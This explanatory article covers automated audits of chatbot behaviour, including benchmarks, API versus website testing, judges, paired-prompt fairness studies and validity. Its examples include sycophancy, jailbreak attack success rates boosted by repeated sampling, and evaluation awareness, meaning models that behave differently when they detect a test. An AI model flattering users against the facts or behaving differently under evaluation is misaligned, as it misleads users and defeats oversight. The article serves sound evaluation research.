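# Automated audits that compare chatbot responses across models and versions

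## What an automated chatbot audit is and what it is made of

An automated chatbot audit is a study in which software sends prompts to one or more chatbots, stores the responses, and compares them with one another or with a known right answer. Researchers turn these comparisons into scores of behaviour, such as the share of responses that contain a false statement or the share that flatter the user. The chatbot or model under study is the *target*. Many audits are run by researchers outside the company that built the target, who often have no more access to it than a customer has.

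The word "audit" has other meanings in discussions of AI. The German Marshall Fund's policy paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* says there is "no settled understanding" of what an algorithmic audit is. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) use one definition from Birhane and colleagues, in which an audit is an independent assessment of a named system against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the word for something much larger, in which outside experts verify an AI company's safety and security claims with access to its training processes, governance records and staff. A chatbot audit requires only the ability to send the chatbot questions and read its answers. Harvey and colleagues designed their method to need no more access than that, so that a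 company's own staff, outsiders and even individual users could apply it.

### Benchmarks, manual tests and internal monitoring

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually with known answers, that measures how well a model can do something, such as answer graduate-level science questions. A chatbot audit usually examines what a target tends to do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, makes the same distinction in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which separates capability evaluations from "propensity" evaluations and does not cover the latter. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, also describes automated benchmarks as a common tool that cannot meet every objective.

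Whether a study tests capability or audits behaviour affects how researchers write its prompts. In a capability test, they may reword a prompt until each model does its best, since a clumsy prompt may not show the most a model can do. In an audit of behaviour, they may keep the clumsy prompt because it may be exactly what users type. The two kinds of study can overlap. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) audited the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites with standard benchmark questions designed to test capability.

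In manual testing, people type the prompts and read the answers themselves. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, used both manual and automated testing to study how chatbots handled questions about the 2024 European and US elections. For Gemini and ChatGPT, they typed 100 queries in five languages. For Microsoft's Copilot, they wrote software that asked 100 questions in ten languages, twice each, for a total of 2,000 queries. Manual testing is a good way to find where problems occur. Software can repeat a question at set intervals, with the same browser settings and network address, often enough to show whether a refusal is systematic or random.

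The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated scoring puts researchers under pressure to measure what a machine can score easily instead of what they set out to measure. Its guide recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a sample, and treats automated evaluation as a complement to manual work. Many studies combine automated and manual steps. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a model write the user's side of each conversation, while research assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT's website by hand.

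A developer that monitors its own product has logs of real conversations and knows which model produced each answer. Outsiders see only what the developer publishes. OpenAI and Anthropic have released a few reports on how people use their chatbots, but Kirgis and colleagues write that independent evaluators must take these "at face value". An audit lets outsiders collect their own evidence, using prompts supplied by the researchers. If 5% of the responses to those prompts contain harmful advice, the rate in everyday use could still be far lower or far higher.

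### From housing tests to chatbots

Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords. Social scientists later used it to study the job market, sending employers equivalent résumés under the names "Emily" and "Lakisha" and comparing how each was treated.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the audit method to online platforms. Its opening case was SABRE, a flight reservation system that American Airlines ran for its own flights and those of its competitors. The airline's staff chose display rules that put American's flights at the top, and its president told Congress that this was the reason for having the system. A single search may not reveal that kind of bias, so an auditor has to send many queries and look for a pattern. The housing studies had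 estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an audit of a search engine in practice examines one company, which may well oppose it.

Sandvig and colleagues outlined five audit designs. Researchers could read the platform's code, survey its users, send it repeated queries by script (a "scraping audit"), write programs that pose as users (a "sock puppet audit"), or pay people to act as testers. They considered paid testers the most promising option, largely because US computer-misuse law and the platforms' terms of service made scripts and false accounts legally risky. Automated chatbot audits most closely resemble scraping and sock puppet audits.

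Researchers first used algorithm audits to study systems that predict, classify and recommend, and by 2021 there were enough of these studies for a systematic literature review, *Problematic Machine Behavior*. Researchers later audited chatbots too. Harvey and colleagues asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, equivalent questions in different dialects of English. Their audit used the same design as the résumé experiment, but varied the dialect instead of the applicant's name.

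Earlier audits recorded outcomes that auditors could count directly, such as whether an employer called an applicant back or how a search engine ranked its results. A chatbot returns paragraphs, which someone has to interpret before counting anything. Sock puppets, the programs that pose as users, have also changed. Conventional ones follow a script, while a language model can keep up the user's side of an unplanned conversation.

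### One prompt through the pipeline

Researchers who want to know whether chatbots warn people about risky combinations of medicines might use the prompt "I take lisinopril for my blood pressure. Can I have ibuprofen for my back?" A script can send it to the target chatbot in two ways.

The *API*, or application programming interface, is the channel through which software sends requests to a model. It is cheap and fast, and it lets researchers control settings that ordinary users never see, such as the temperature, which governs how much chance enters the choice of words, and the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. The *chat interface* is the website or app through which the public talks to the chatbot. The company writes the system prompt for this interface and may add moderation filters, a memory of earlier conversations and tools such as web search.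 Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish *models*, which researchers reach through the API, from *systems*, the consumer products that contain them. Companies do not generally disclose which exact model produced a given answer on the website, so researchers can only approximately match it to a model in the API, even when the names agree. An audit through the API is evidence about the model, and researchers have to test separately whether the product behaves the same way.

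When the response arrives, the script stores it word for word, along with the date, the target's name and the settings. The researchers have written a *rubric*, the rules for scoring each response. Theirs gives one point to a response that warns that ibuprofen can work against lisinopril and strain the kidneys, and no point to any other. They have also asked a pharmacist to answer the question, and they use this answer as the *reference*, the standard for comparison. An official document or an earlier response from the same target can also serve as the reference. A person can score a few dozen responses, but for thousands, researchers usually use a *judge*, a second model that reads each response and returns a score.

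One response is weak evidence, so the script asks the question five times, each time in a fresh conversation. If the warning appears in four of the five responses, the average is 80%. *Test-retest agreement*, the chance that two runs of the same question get the same score, is lower. Five runs make ten pairs, and only six of those pairs agree, which gives 60%. The script does the same with the other 199 prompts, and the researchers average the scores into one figure for the target, perhaps 78%. If a rival chatbot gets 84%, they will probably report the *contrast*, the difference of six percentage points, because that is what a reader choosing between the two wants to know.

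An average can hide the worst cases. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, describe a scoring tool for organisations, such as a Norwegian public agency, that must choose between models before anyone has built a suitable benchmark. The judge gives the conversation in each of N scenarios a severity s, from 0 for the gravest failure up to 4, and the overall score is

Score = (100 / 4N) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N),

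which runs from 0 to 100. Beside it they report a critical rate, the share of scenarios with a severity of 0. Take two invented targets and eight scenarios. The first target gets five 4s, two 3s and a 0, and the second gets two 4s and six 3s. Both add up to 26 out of a possible 32, so both score 81 and the contrast between them is zero. Yet the first target failed as badly as the rubric allows in one scenario out of eight, and the second never did.

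### Adding an auditor

People often go on talking after the first answer, and some behaviour, such as giving in to a user who insists, can only appear in a longer exchange. To study it, researchers bring in another model, the *auditor*, which plays the user and writes the messages to the target. (The auditor is always a model here; the people are the researchers.)

The auditor works from a *seed instruction*, a short description of a scenario. For the medicines study it might read: "A man has stopped taking his blood pressure tablets because a friend told him to. He wants encouragement and gets irritated when he does not receive it." The auditor turns this into an opening message, reads the target's response, writes the next message, and continues for up to a set number of turns. The full record of the conversation is the *transcript*, which the judge scores against the rubric. *Inspect Petri*,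 Meridian Labs' software tool for such audits, also uses this arrangement.

This realism means researchers cannot send every target identical words, as they can with single prompts. The auditor adapts its messages to each target's replies, so the conversations diverge as soon as two targets respond differently. Researchers can still hold fixed what Gautam and colleagues call the *instrument*: the scenarios, the rubric, the auditor and the judge with their instructions, the turn limit, the sampling settings and the number of repeats. Changing any of these creates a new instrument, whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. The government evaluators' guide also calls for the same scoring for everything under comparison, but it allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to draw out the best each model can do.

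### Three comparisons

Comparing different models helps a buyer choose between them. For example, a town council that wants a chatbot for its website might send two candidates the same 300 questions about parking, rubbish collection and local tax, and find that one gives a made-up phone number in 2% of its responses and the other in 7%.

Researchers can also compare versions of one product over time. For example, a debt charity might send the same hundred prompts to a chatbot on the first of every month. In March, the share of responses that recommend a payday loan might rise from 3% to 11%, although the name on the website has not changed since February.

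Comparing responses with a reference requires only one target and one round of questions. For example, a consumer group might ask a chatbot how long buyers have to return faulty goods in each of twenty countries, check the answers against the statutes, and find that four answers are wrong.

In practice these overlap. The council needed a reference, a list of real phone numbers, to count the made-up ones. But a comparison of two models doesn't always need a reference. A judge can decide which of two responses is more flattering without knowing how flattering a response should be.

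### Why chatbots are hard to audit

Chatbot responses vary by chance, so the same prompt can produce a warning now and none a minute later, and a small difference between two targets may be luck. Companies also change the model, system prompt or filters behind a product without changing its name. Such a *silent update* can make a finding outdated within weeks, and if it happens during data collection, the researchers' score will average two versions of the product. Users can type anything, so any list of prompts is a small and debatable sample of what they do type. The judge is often a language model, and its own errors and biases can be mistaken for differences between the targets.

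A score can also fail to measure the behaviour it is named after. How well it measures that behaviour is its *construct validity*. For example, a rubric for flattery that counts compliments will miss a chatbot that gives none but agrees with everything. The last difficulty is that a model may recognise from the wording or the set-up that it is in a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and may then behave differently than it would with a real user. Anthropic points out that the researcher can then no longer see how the model behaves in general. Classic audit studies had a similar problem because, as Sandvig and colleagues observed, they worked only as long as the landlords and employers did not know about them.

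## Deciding what to measure and writing the prompts

Suppose a company releases a new version of its chatbot, and a consumer group wants to know whether it is more sycophantic than the old one. That question is too vague to test with a script. Before writing any prompts, the group has to decide which behaviour it means by "sycophantic", which population of prompts its finding should apply to, whether it will count responses, questions or whole conversations, what comparisons it will make, and what a response must do to qualify as an example of the behaviour.

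### Naming the behaviour

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that the word "sycophancy" covers several related behaviours. A chatbot may defer to the user's position or flatter the user as a person, and it may do either openly or indirectly, through framing, omission and tone. Forty-four of the papers cover chatbots that openly contradict a correct answer to side with a user's mistake. Only one covers indirect flattery in which a chatbot lowers its standards for the user's work.

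The choice of which behaviour to measure can reverse a ranking. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, a benchmark that challenges models' factual answers, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures how models validate people and accept their framing when giving personal advice. Ye and colleagues suggest that both results may be right, since a model trained to withstand factual challenges can still be sycophantic in emotional conversations.

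They also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The average ratings were very stable, with a reliability of 0.96, but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18. A rubric written by one researcher will therefore reflect that person's own idea of where sycophancy begins. Experts rated both open and implicit deference to the user's position as sycophantic (1.13 and 1.20 on average). They also rated open flattery of the person as sycophantic (1.15), but implicit flattery as barely so (0.14).

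The consumer group decides to study one of the less disputed behaviours: endorsing a false factual claim because the user believes it.

### From a behaviour to a claim

The group now needs a rule for what counts as a case of sycophancy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions, all of which must be met: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a self-image; the response shifts towards that cue; and the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, for example because the response drops a needed correction or sounds more certain than the evidence allows. In one of their examples, a user says that an adviser is overreacting and that a paper's introduction is already clear enough for a top conference. A response is sycophantic if it calls the adviser too cautious and advises against spending much time on revisions, but not if it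 praises the introduction's strengths and suggests checking the motivation first.

Three annotators applied the rule to 48 items. Their agreement on the final verdict was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed least, at 0.46, on whether the user had given a cue at all. An audit can largely avoid this problem because the researchers write the cue into the prompt themselves.

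Some rules can be applied without knowing the right answer. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) defines sycophancy as offering a greater share of considerations for the user's initial leaning than against it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses accounts of the same conflict from both sides. If the chatbot tells each party that they did nothing wrong, it has contradicted itself, whoever was to blame.

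The unit of analysis matters because one question can produce many responses. If the group sends 200 questions five times each, it gets 1,000 responses, but the repeats are not new evidence about other questions. Whole conversations may also give different results from single responses. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of the others.

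That leaves the contrast. A chatbot may endorse a false claim simply because it doesn't know better, so the group asks each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating the false belief. These invented results show why:

| Share of responses endorsing the false claim | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 12% | 3% |
| User states the false belief | 18% | 15% |
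| Added by the user's belief | 6 points | 12 points |

The new version makes fewer errors in both conditions, but its error rate rises twice as much when the user states a false belief. The second row shows which version gives safer answers, and the third shows which is more sycophantic. The group can now claim that, for English-language health questions of the kind people put to chatbots, stating a false belief raises the rate of endorsement by more percentage points in the new version than in the old.

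### Where the prompts come from

Logged questions show what people actually type. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) used them in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* to test advice on digital security. Earlier studies had relied on questions written by experts. They began with WildChat, a collection of 3.2 million real conversations with chatbots, and removed toxic and non-English conversations, duplicates and very long prompts, which left 1.7 million prompts. Language models then voted on which of these were about security and privacy, and selected 14,727. On a set of 500 hand-labelled prompts, 98% of the prompts the models selected were relevant, and they selected 86% of all the relevant ones.

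Two researchers read 1,659 of the selected prompts to find 270 that asked for advice, 30 for each of nine topics. The equal numbers allowed rare topics to be tested as thoroughly as common ones, but the final set no longer reflected how often people ask about each topic. In a sample of 171 prompts, only ten depended on earlier messages, so taking prompts out of their conversations did limited damage.

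A developer can take prompts from its own logs, and often picks the hard cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a test set built around conversations that earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set do not represent average use.

Experts can write scenarios that are serious but rare in logs, or that depend on local law. Gautam and colleagues needed such scenarios for Norwegian public services because they found that NorEval, a collection of 24 Norwegian datasets, had no safety component. Their validation used eight scenarios on safety and law. They openly treat a set of scenarios like this as the definition of the population being measured, so a score from these eight applies only to the concerns they cover.

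Reusing existing benchmark items saves work and lets researchers compare their results with earlier ones. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 42.6% reused data from other benchmarks. But reused items still reflect the purposes they were written for. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so it cannot test how well a model handles harder arithmetic.

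Models can write thousands of prompts. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues generated tests this way and found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Bean and colleagues advise checking every item for quality and relevance, especially in large generated sets.

Researchers can also invent the facts, as Crayton did with made-up entities, so that no target can have memorised the answer. The consumer group could describe a fictional medicine, give its maximum dose, and have the user misremember that dose. These prompts are less realistic, because nobody asks a chatbot about a medicine that doesn't exist, and the prompt has to supply information that a real user would leave out.

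The group's claim is about what people really ask, so logged questions suit that claim best. The group could add questions about invented medicines to check whether memorised answers explain the result.

### Contamination, wording and coverage

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers have entered a model's training data. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind. They recommend keeping some test items private. For its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI used some biology questions that its staff had written with a partner and never published. The drawback is that outsiders cannot inspect private questions.

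The greater danger in an audit of behaviour is that the developer trains the model on the published prompts and improves its behaviour only on those. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against known attacks, it took half the prompts from an attacking model that had not been used to generate the training data. The consumer group could similarly publish some of its questions and hold back the rest for the next version.

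Leading wording can create the behaviour that an audit then reports. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that in OpenAI's 2025 test of political bias, the company's models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. An overall score therefore depends partly on how many charged prompts the researchers include. The consumer group is studying leading wording itself, so it has to fix how strong that wording is, because "I think" and "my doctor told me" put very different amounts of pressure on a chatbot.

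Convenience often determines what a test covers. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took their items only from readily accessible datasets, while 17.1% used random sampling for at least some items. Restricting the language narrows coverage further. Kim and colleagues kept only English prompts, and Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* notes that every prompt in the political test was in American English and about US issues. Results from such a test can support a claim about American users but may not hold in Brazil or even in Britain.

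### Paired prompts and the first-person fairness study

The neutral and leading versions of the health questions are an example of paired prompts, which are identical except for one attribute. If the responses differ by more than chance would explain, the attribute caused the difference. Studies of discrimination use the same design and vary the user's name, age or dialect.

The best-known example is OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), which studied fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Most earlier work had studied fairness towards people whom an algorithm judges, such as loan applicants. Because ChatGPT can store a user's name, the researchers took the first messages of real chats and generated new responses as if the user had a different first name. They could not replay whole chats, because a changed first response might have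 changed what the user wrote next. The study covered six models, two genders, four racial or ethnic groups and millions of chats, broken down into 66 common tasks in nine domains.

A language model compared the responses in each pair and judged whether the difference reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by steering Mary towards nursing and John towards medicine. Chance will sometimes produce such a pair, but it will produce the reverse just as often. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes to remove the effect of chance and leave only the effect of the names.

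The researchers found no statistically significant differences in response quality. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall, but this average hid a higher rate when users asked for a story, where the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. Every other model stayed below 1% on every task. On the models and tasks they compared, bias was 3 to 12 times larger before reinforcement learning, the late stage of training that rewards preferred responses.

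Human raters largely agreed with the model's judgements on gender but less on race, so the results on race are weaker evidence. The 66 tasks covered only about a third of prompts. Outsiders can reuse the method, but they can't repeat the study itself because the chats are private.

One of its examples shows that the result for a single pair can depend on one word of the prompt. A user asks for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The researchers compared responses to users named Ashley and Anthony. The model split 5 to 95 between the two readings for one name and 48 to 52 for the other. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference disappeared.

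OpenAI has kept a version of the test, which appears in the system card for GPT-5.5. The card for GPT-5.6 describes a set of more than 600 prompts that follow an opening such as "Hi, I'm Ashley". GPT-4o judges the differences between responses to male and female names. OpenAI chose prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini and that it considers ten times harder than ordinary traffic. It then divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in normal use. This estimate deserves less trust than the 2024 figures because it assumes that the same factor of ten holds for every model, and because prompts that brought out the biases of an old model may miss those of a new one.

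Researchers outside OpenAI have questioned what a name signals. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests models acting as agents, gives each profile six names that signal three racial groups and two genders. Names also suggest social class and vary in familiarity, so it treats any gap as a response to "the whole bundle a name carries". *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes two recent studies. In one, Tonneau and colleagues found over 14.8 million prompts that different cues for the same group changed responses in only partly overlapping ways, and even the direction of the bias could depend on the cue. In the other, Vohra and Ravikiran varied only the names in job and loan applications and in medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Whether they asked the model to rate applicants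 or rank them mattered about as much as the demographic differences.

Names also don't indicate how people write. When Harvey and colleagues varied the dialect of their prompts, Amazon's Rufus gave lower-quality responses to minoritised forms of English, and typing errors widened the gap.

Swapping an attribute can also make a prompt implausible. If a script changes "woman" to "man" in a message about the user's pregnancy, the target will respond to the oddity. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) uses a model to reject texts with impossible combinations of sex, age and family role before sending them to any target.

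### When two rates can be compared

Even with good prompts, two scores may not be comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which researchers get a model to comply. Researchers usually do this with a jailbreak, a trick for getting round the model's safety training. Each rate estimates an underlying probability. Comparing two rates is sound if the two probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its own probability well (measurement validity). Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, for example, fails the first condition, however large the trial.

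Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies of jailbreaks do much the same. One reported that its method succeeded on 89% of prompts and a rival on 31%. The rival got one response per prompt. The new method drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising. If a prompt works only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

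1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

To measure the effect of repetition alone, researchers sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. The model complied at least once for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

The consumer group could make the same mistake. If every question has a 15% chance of producing an endorsement, the rate per response is 15%, but the share of questions with at least one endorsement in five tries is 56%. Both measures are valid, but comparing one version's rate per response with the other version's share of questions would be meaningless.

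The prompts themselves can make a measurement invalid. One study reported high attack success on prompts that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two harmless requests, which a model can answer without being unsafe.

It can also fail in the judge. If α is the true rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

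(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

Suppose two systems both comply half the time, and a judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, it catches 76% of the compliant responses and wrongly flags 16% of the others, so it reports 46% compliance. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report a judge's errors separately for each system, which few studies do.

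### Construct validity

All of these problems threaten a score's construct validity. Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark authors deal with it. From more than 46,000 papers at leading conferences up to 2024, they selected 445 that introduced a benchmark, which 29 experts reviewed using a fixed set of questions. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

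Agreement between reviewers was moderate on the 46 papers that two people read, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, and most of the benchmarks it covers measured abilities. It is indirect evidence about chatbot audits, but its questions are easy to apply to them.

The consumer group's audit has *face validity* if its prompts look like cases of a mistaken user seeking an answer. It has *content validity* if the prompts cover the important kinds of mistake, about doses and symptoms as well as diets. It has *ecological validity* if the prompts and setting resemble real use, and *predictive validity* if the score predicts what the chatbot does later with real users.

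A score has *convergent validity* if it rises and falls with scores on other tests of the same behaviour, and *discriminant validity* if it does not simply follow scores on tests of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both criteria to 56 benchmarks. The group's neutral questions help with discriminant validity. Without them, the score would largely track medical knowledge, and a better-informed model would look less sycophantic regardless of how it responded to pressure.

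Some researchers resist defining sycophancy strictly. Li and colleagues discuss the views that a loose definition leaves more room for discovery and that what counts as sycophancy depends on the setting, since emotional support and teaching call for different responses. Both views are reasonable for exploratory work, but they don't help someone comparing two versions of a chatbot, who needs to apply the same rule to both, even if that rule covers only health questions.

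Gautam and colleagues reply more practically that an agency choosing a model this year cannot wait for a fully validated test. They ask first for "instrumental validity", meaning that scores should respond to a known difference in safety, depend more on the target than on the auditor or judge, and settle when researchers repeat the audit. Their tool passed, separating ordinary models from copies with the refusal behaviour removed, and its scores settled to within about a point after ten runs. They say this does not establish construct validity. Passing does rule out a score that is mostly noise, but the known difference was in refusals, so it offers little assurance about a behaviour like sycophancy, which involves no refusal.

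When OpenAI changes its tests, it reruns older models on the new tests. It warns in its GPT-6 Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change.

Chouldechova and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers who attack a model to find out what can go wrong don't need to estimate a rate. If the consumer group gets a single response telling a diabetic user that it is safe to stop taking insulin, it can report that response without knowing how often such responses occur.

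## Collecting responses through the API or the chat interface

The consumer group must now put its health questions to both versions of the chatbot, through the API or on the website. The two routes can give different scores because a chat product does a lot of processing before and after the model handles a message.

### Between the user and the model

When a man types "Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril?" into a chat product, the company's software first decides which model will answer, a step called routing. The decision may depend on his subscription or on whether the company has placed his account in an experiment. The software then adds text that he doesn't see: the company's system prompt, any standing instructions he has saved and, if memory is on, notes from his earlier conversations. The model may search the web before it answers, and it uses the temperature and amount of reasoning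 the company has set. A filter may stop the question before the model receives it, or withhold the answer afterwards. Finally, the page displays the text with headings, lists and links.

An API request leaves out most of what the chat interface adds. The researchers name the model, write a system prompt or leave it empty, and receive plain text. The model has no memory of earlier conversations and no web search unless the researchers supply them. The company still runs the servers and decides which copy of the model answers.

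*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that most audits examine either the model alone or the finished product, and overlook the components in between. Outsiders who find a difference between API and chat interface responses usually can't tell which component caused it.

Some features have no API counterpart. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a mode for personal health questions that can draw on a user's medical records. They manually selected the mode for 50 questions that patients had asked online, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were all about someone else's health, so a parent asking about a sick child may be using a different product from a patient asking about himself.

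### Cost, control and realism

Collecting responses through the API is much faster than through the chat interface. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), an early audit of bias in ChatGPT, used the API to send 34,560 combinations of job vacancies and CVs in about eight hours. When Wang and colleagues collected answers from chatbot websites, they kept to 150 prompts every three hours to stay within the companies' limits. At that rate, 34,560 prompts would take about 29 days.

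Studies that use the API are also easier to repeat, because researchers control the settings and every request starts without history. Some model names in the API include a date, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, which identifies one version of the model. Others, such as gpt-5.3-chat-latest, don't show whether the model has changed. Chatbot websites drop old models sooner than APIs do. Pu and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on ChatGPT's website in April 2026, and by August only GPT-5.3 was still available there.

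Testing through the website is more realistic because it is the product people use. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT behaved differently on the website than through the API in conversations with deluded users. A company can also dispute results from the API. NPR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic objected that a test of election answers had partly used its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive.

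How much the choice between the API and the chat interface matters depends on what the researchers are scoring. Pu and colleagues asked each question three times on the website and three times through the API. With GPT-5.3, website answers averaged 377 words, against 268 through the API, and asked the user for more information in 76% of runs, against 54%. With GPT-5.4, the second difference reversed, to 52% on the website and 77% through the API. The medical content differed much less. For GPT-5.3, two answers from the same route shared about 65% of the clinical points that either one added, and two answers from different routes shared about 62%. An audit of which tests and treatments a chatbot mentions may therefore lose little by using the API, but an audit of how it engages the user could get the direction of a change between versions wrong.

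### Terms of service

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms favour collecting responses through the API. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individual users of ChatGPT to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" or to get around its rate limits, and OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban on extraction. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which govern the API and ChatGPT Enterprise, forbid customers to extract data by any method other than those OpenAI permits through the API. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid access by bot or script unless the user has an API key or Anthropic has explicitly allowed it.

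None of these clauses makes an exception for research. OpenAI may suspend the account of anyone who breaks its terms, which could end a study early. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the terms may restrict automation like theirs, and published their software with guidance on limiting its use. Researchers can avoid automation by typing prompts and copying answers by hand, as Pu and colleagues did for several hundred ChatGPT answers, but this limits the number of questions and repeats.

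### A controlled comparison of seven systems

Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether API results carry over to websites. They compared API and website responses from seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant, GPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. The questions came from nine benchmarks. Six tested general ability, and the researchers kept the 858 most informative of those benchmarks' 28,659 questions. The other three tested social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy. They asked every question five times through the API and five times through the website between 6 March and 24 May 2026.

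Their procedure tried to leave the route as the only difference:

1. They opened new accounts, five for ChatGPT and three each for Claude and Gemini. Accounts with the same company had the same subscription and settings, and all requests came from one network.
2. They started each trial with a new browser profile, free of cookies and history, and turned off memory and other personalisation.
3. They switched off web search and other tools for ChatGPT and Claude. They couldn't do this for Gemini, so they began every Gemini prompt, on both routes, with a request not to search.
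4. Their software held back each question until every website and API session was ready, then sent it to all of them within seconds. An update to a model was therefore unlikely to fall between the two routes.
5. The software typed each prompt into the page instead of pasting it, because one website turned long pasted text into a file attachment.
6. It waited for two signs that an answer was complete and saved the whole page. It then reduced the answer to plain text and used the same extraction and grading program for both routes.

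The first author checked 1,280 answers, mostly ones the program had marked wrong or unreadable, and agreed with its reading of 98.7% of them. According to the paper's methods section, every prompt went into a fresh chat, but according to an appendix, the 200 questions on social bias ran through a single session with a growing history. This discrepancy probably matters little, because the scores moved by less than a point when the researchers reran those questions in separate conversations on two of the systems.

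On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chat interface (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did better through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The difference varied much more across benchmarks than across systems. The rank correlation in the table compares the order of the seven systems on the two routes, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

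| Benchmark | What it tests | API score | Website score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Science exam questions | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 98.7% | 97.0% | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | How a described scene continues | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.75 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% | 0.96 |
| WinoGrande | Which of two words fills a gap | 93.8% | 88.5% | 0.50 |
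| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert factual knowledge | 49.9% | 46.0% | 0.96 |
| AITA | Avoiding sycophancy | 79.1% | 67.2% | 0.50 |

The gap between the API and the website is largest on the sycophancy test. The test pairs people's posts about a conflict with versions rewritten so that the poster is in the wrong, and a system fails if it takes the poster's side both times. Claude Haiku passed 72.6% of pairs through the API but only 44.2% on the website, so an audit that used only the API would have overstated the website's pass rate by 28.4 percentage points.

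The websites were also less consistent. Test-retest agreement averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% on the websites. The largest difference was for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, where agreement fell from 95.9% to 77.5% and accuracy from 94.0% to 75.0%.

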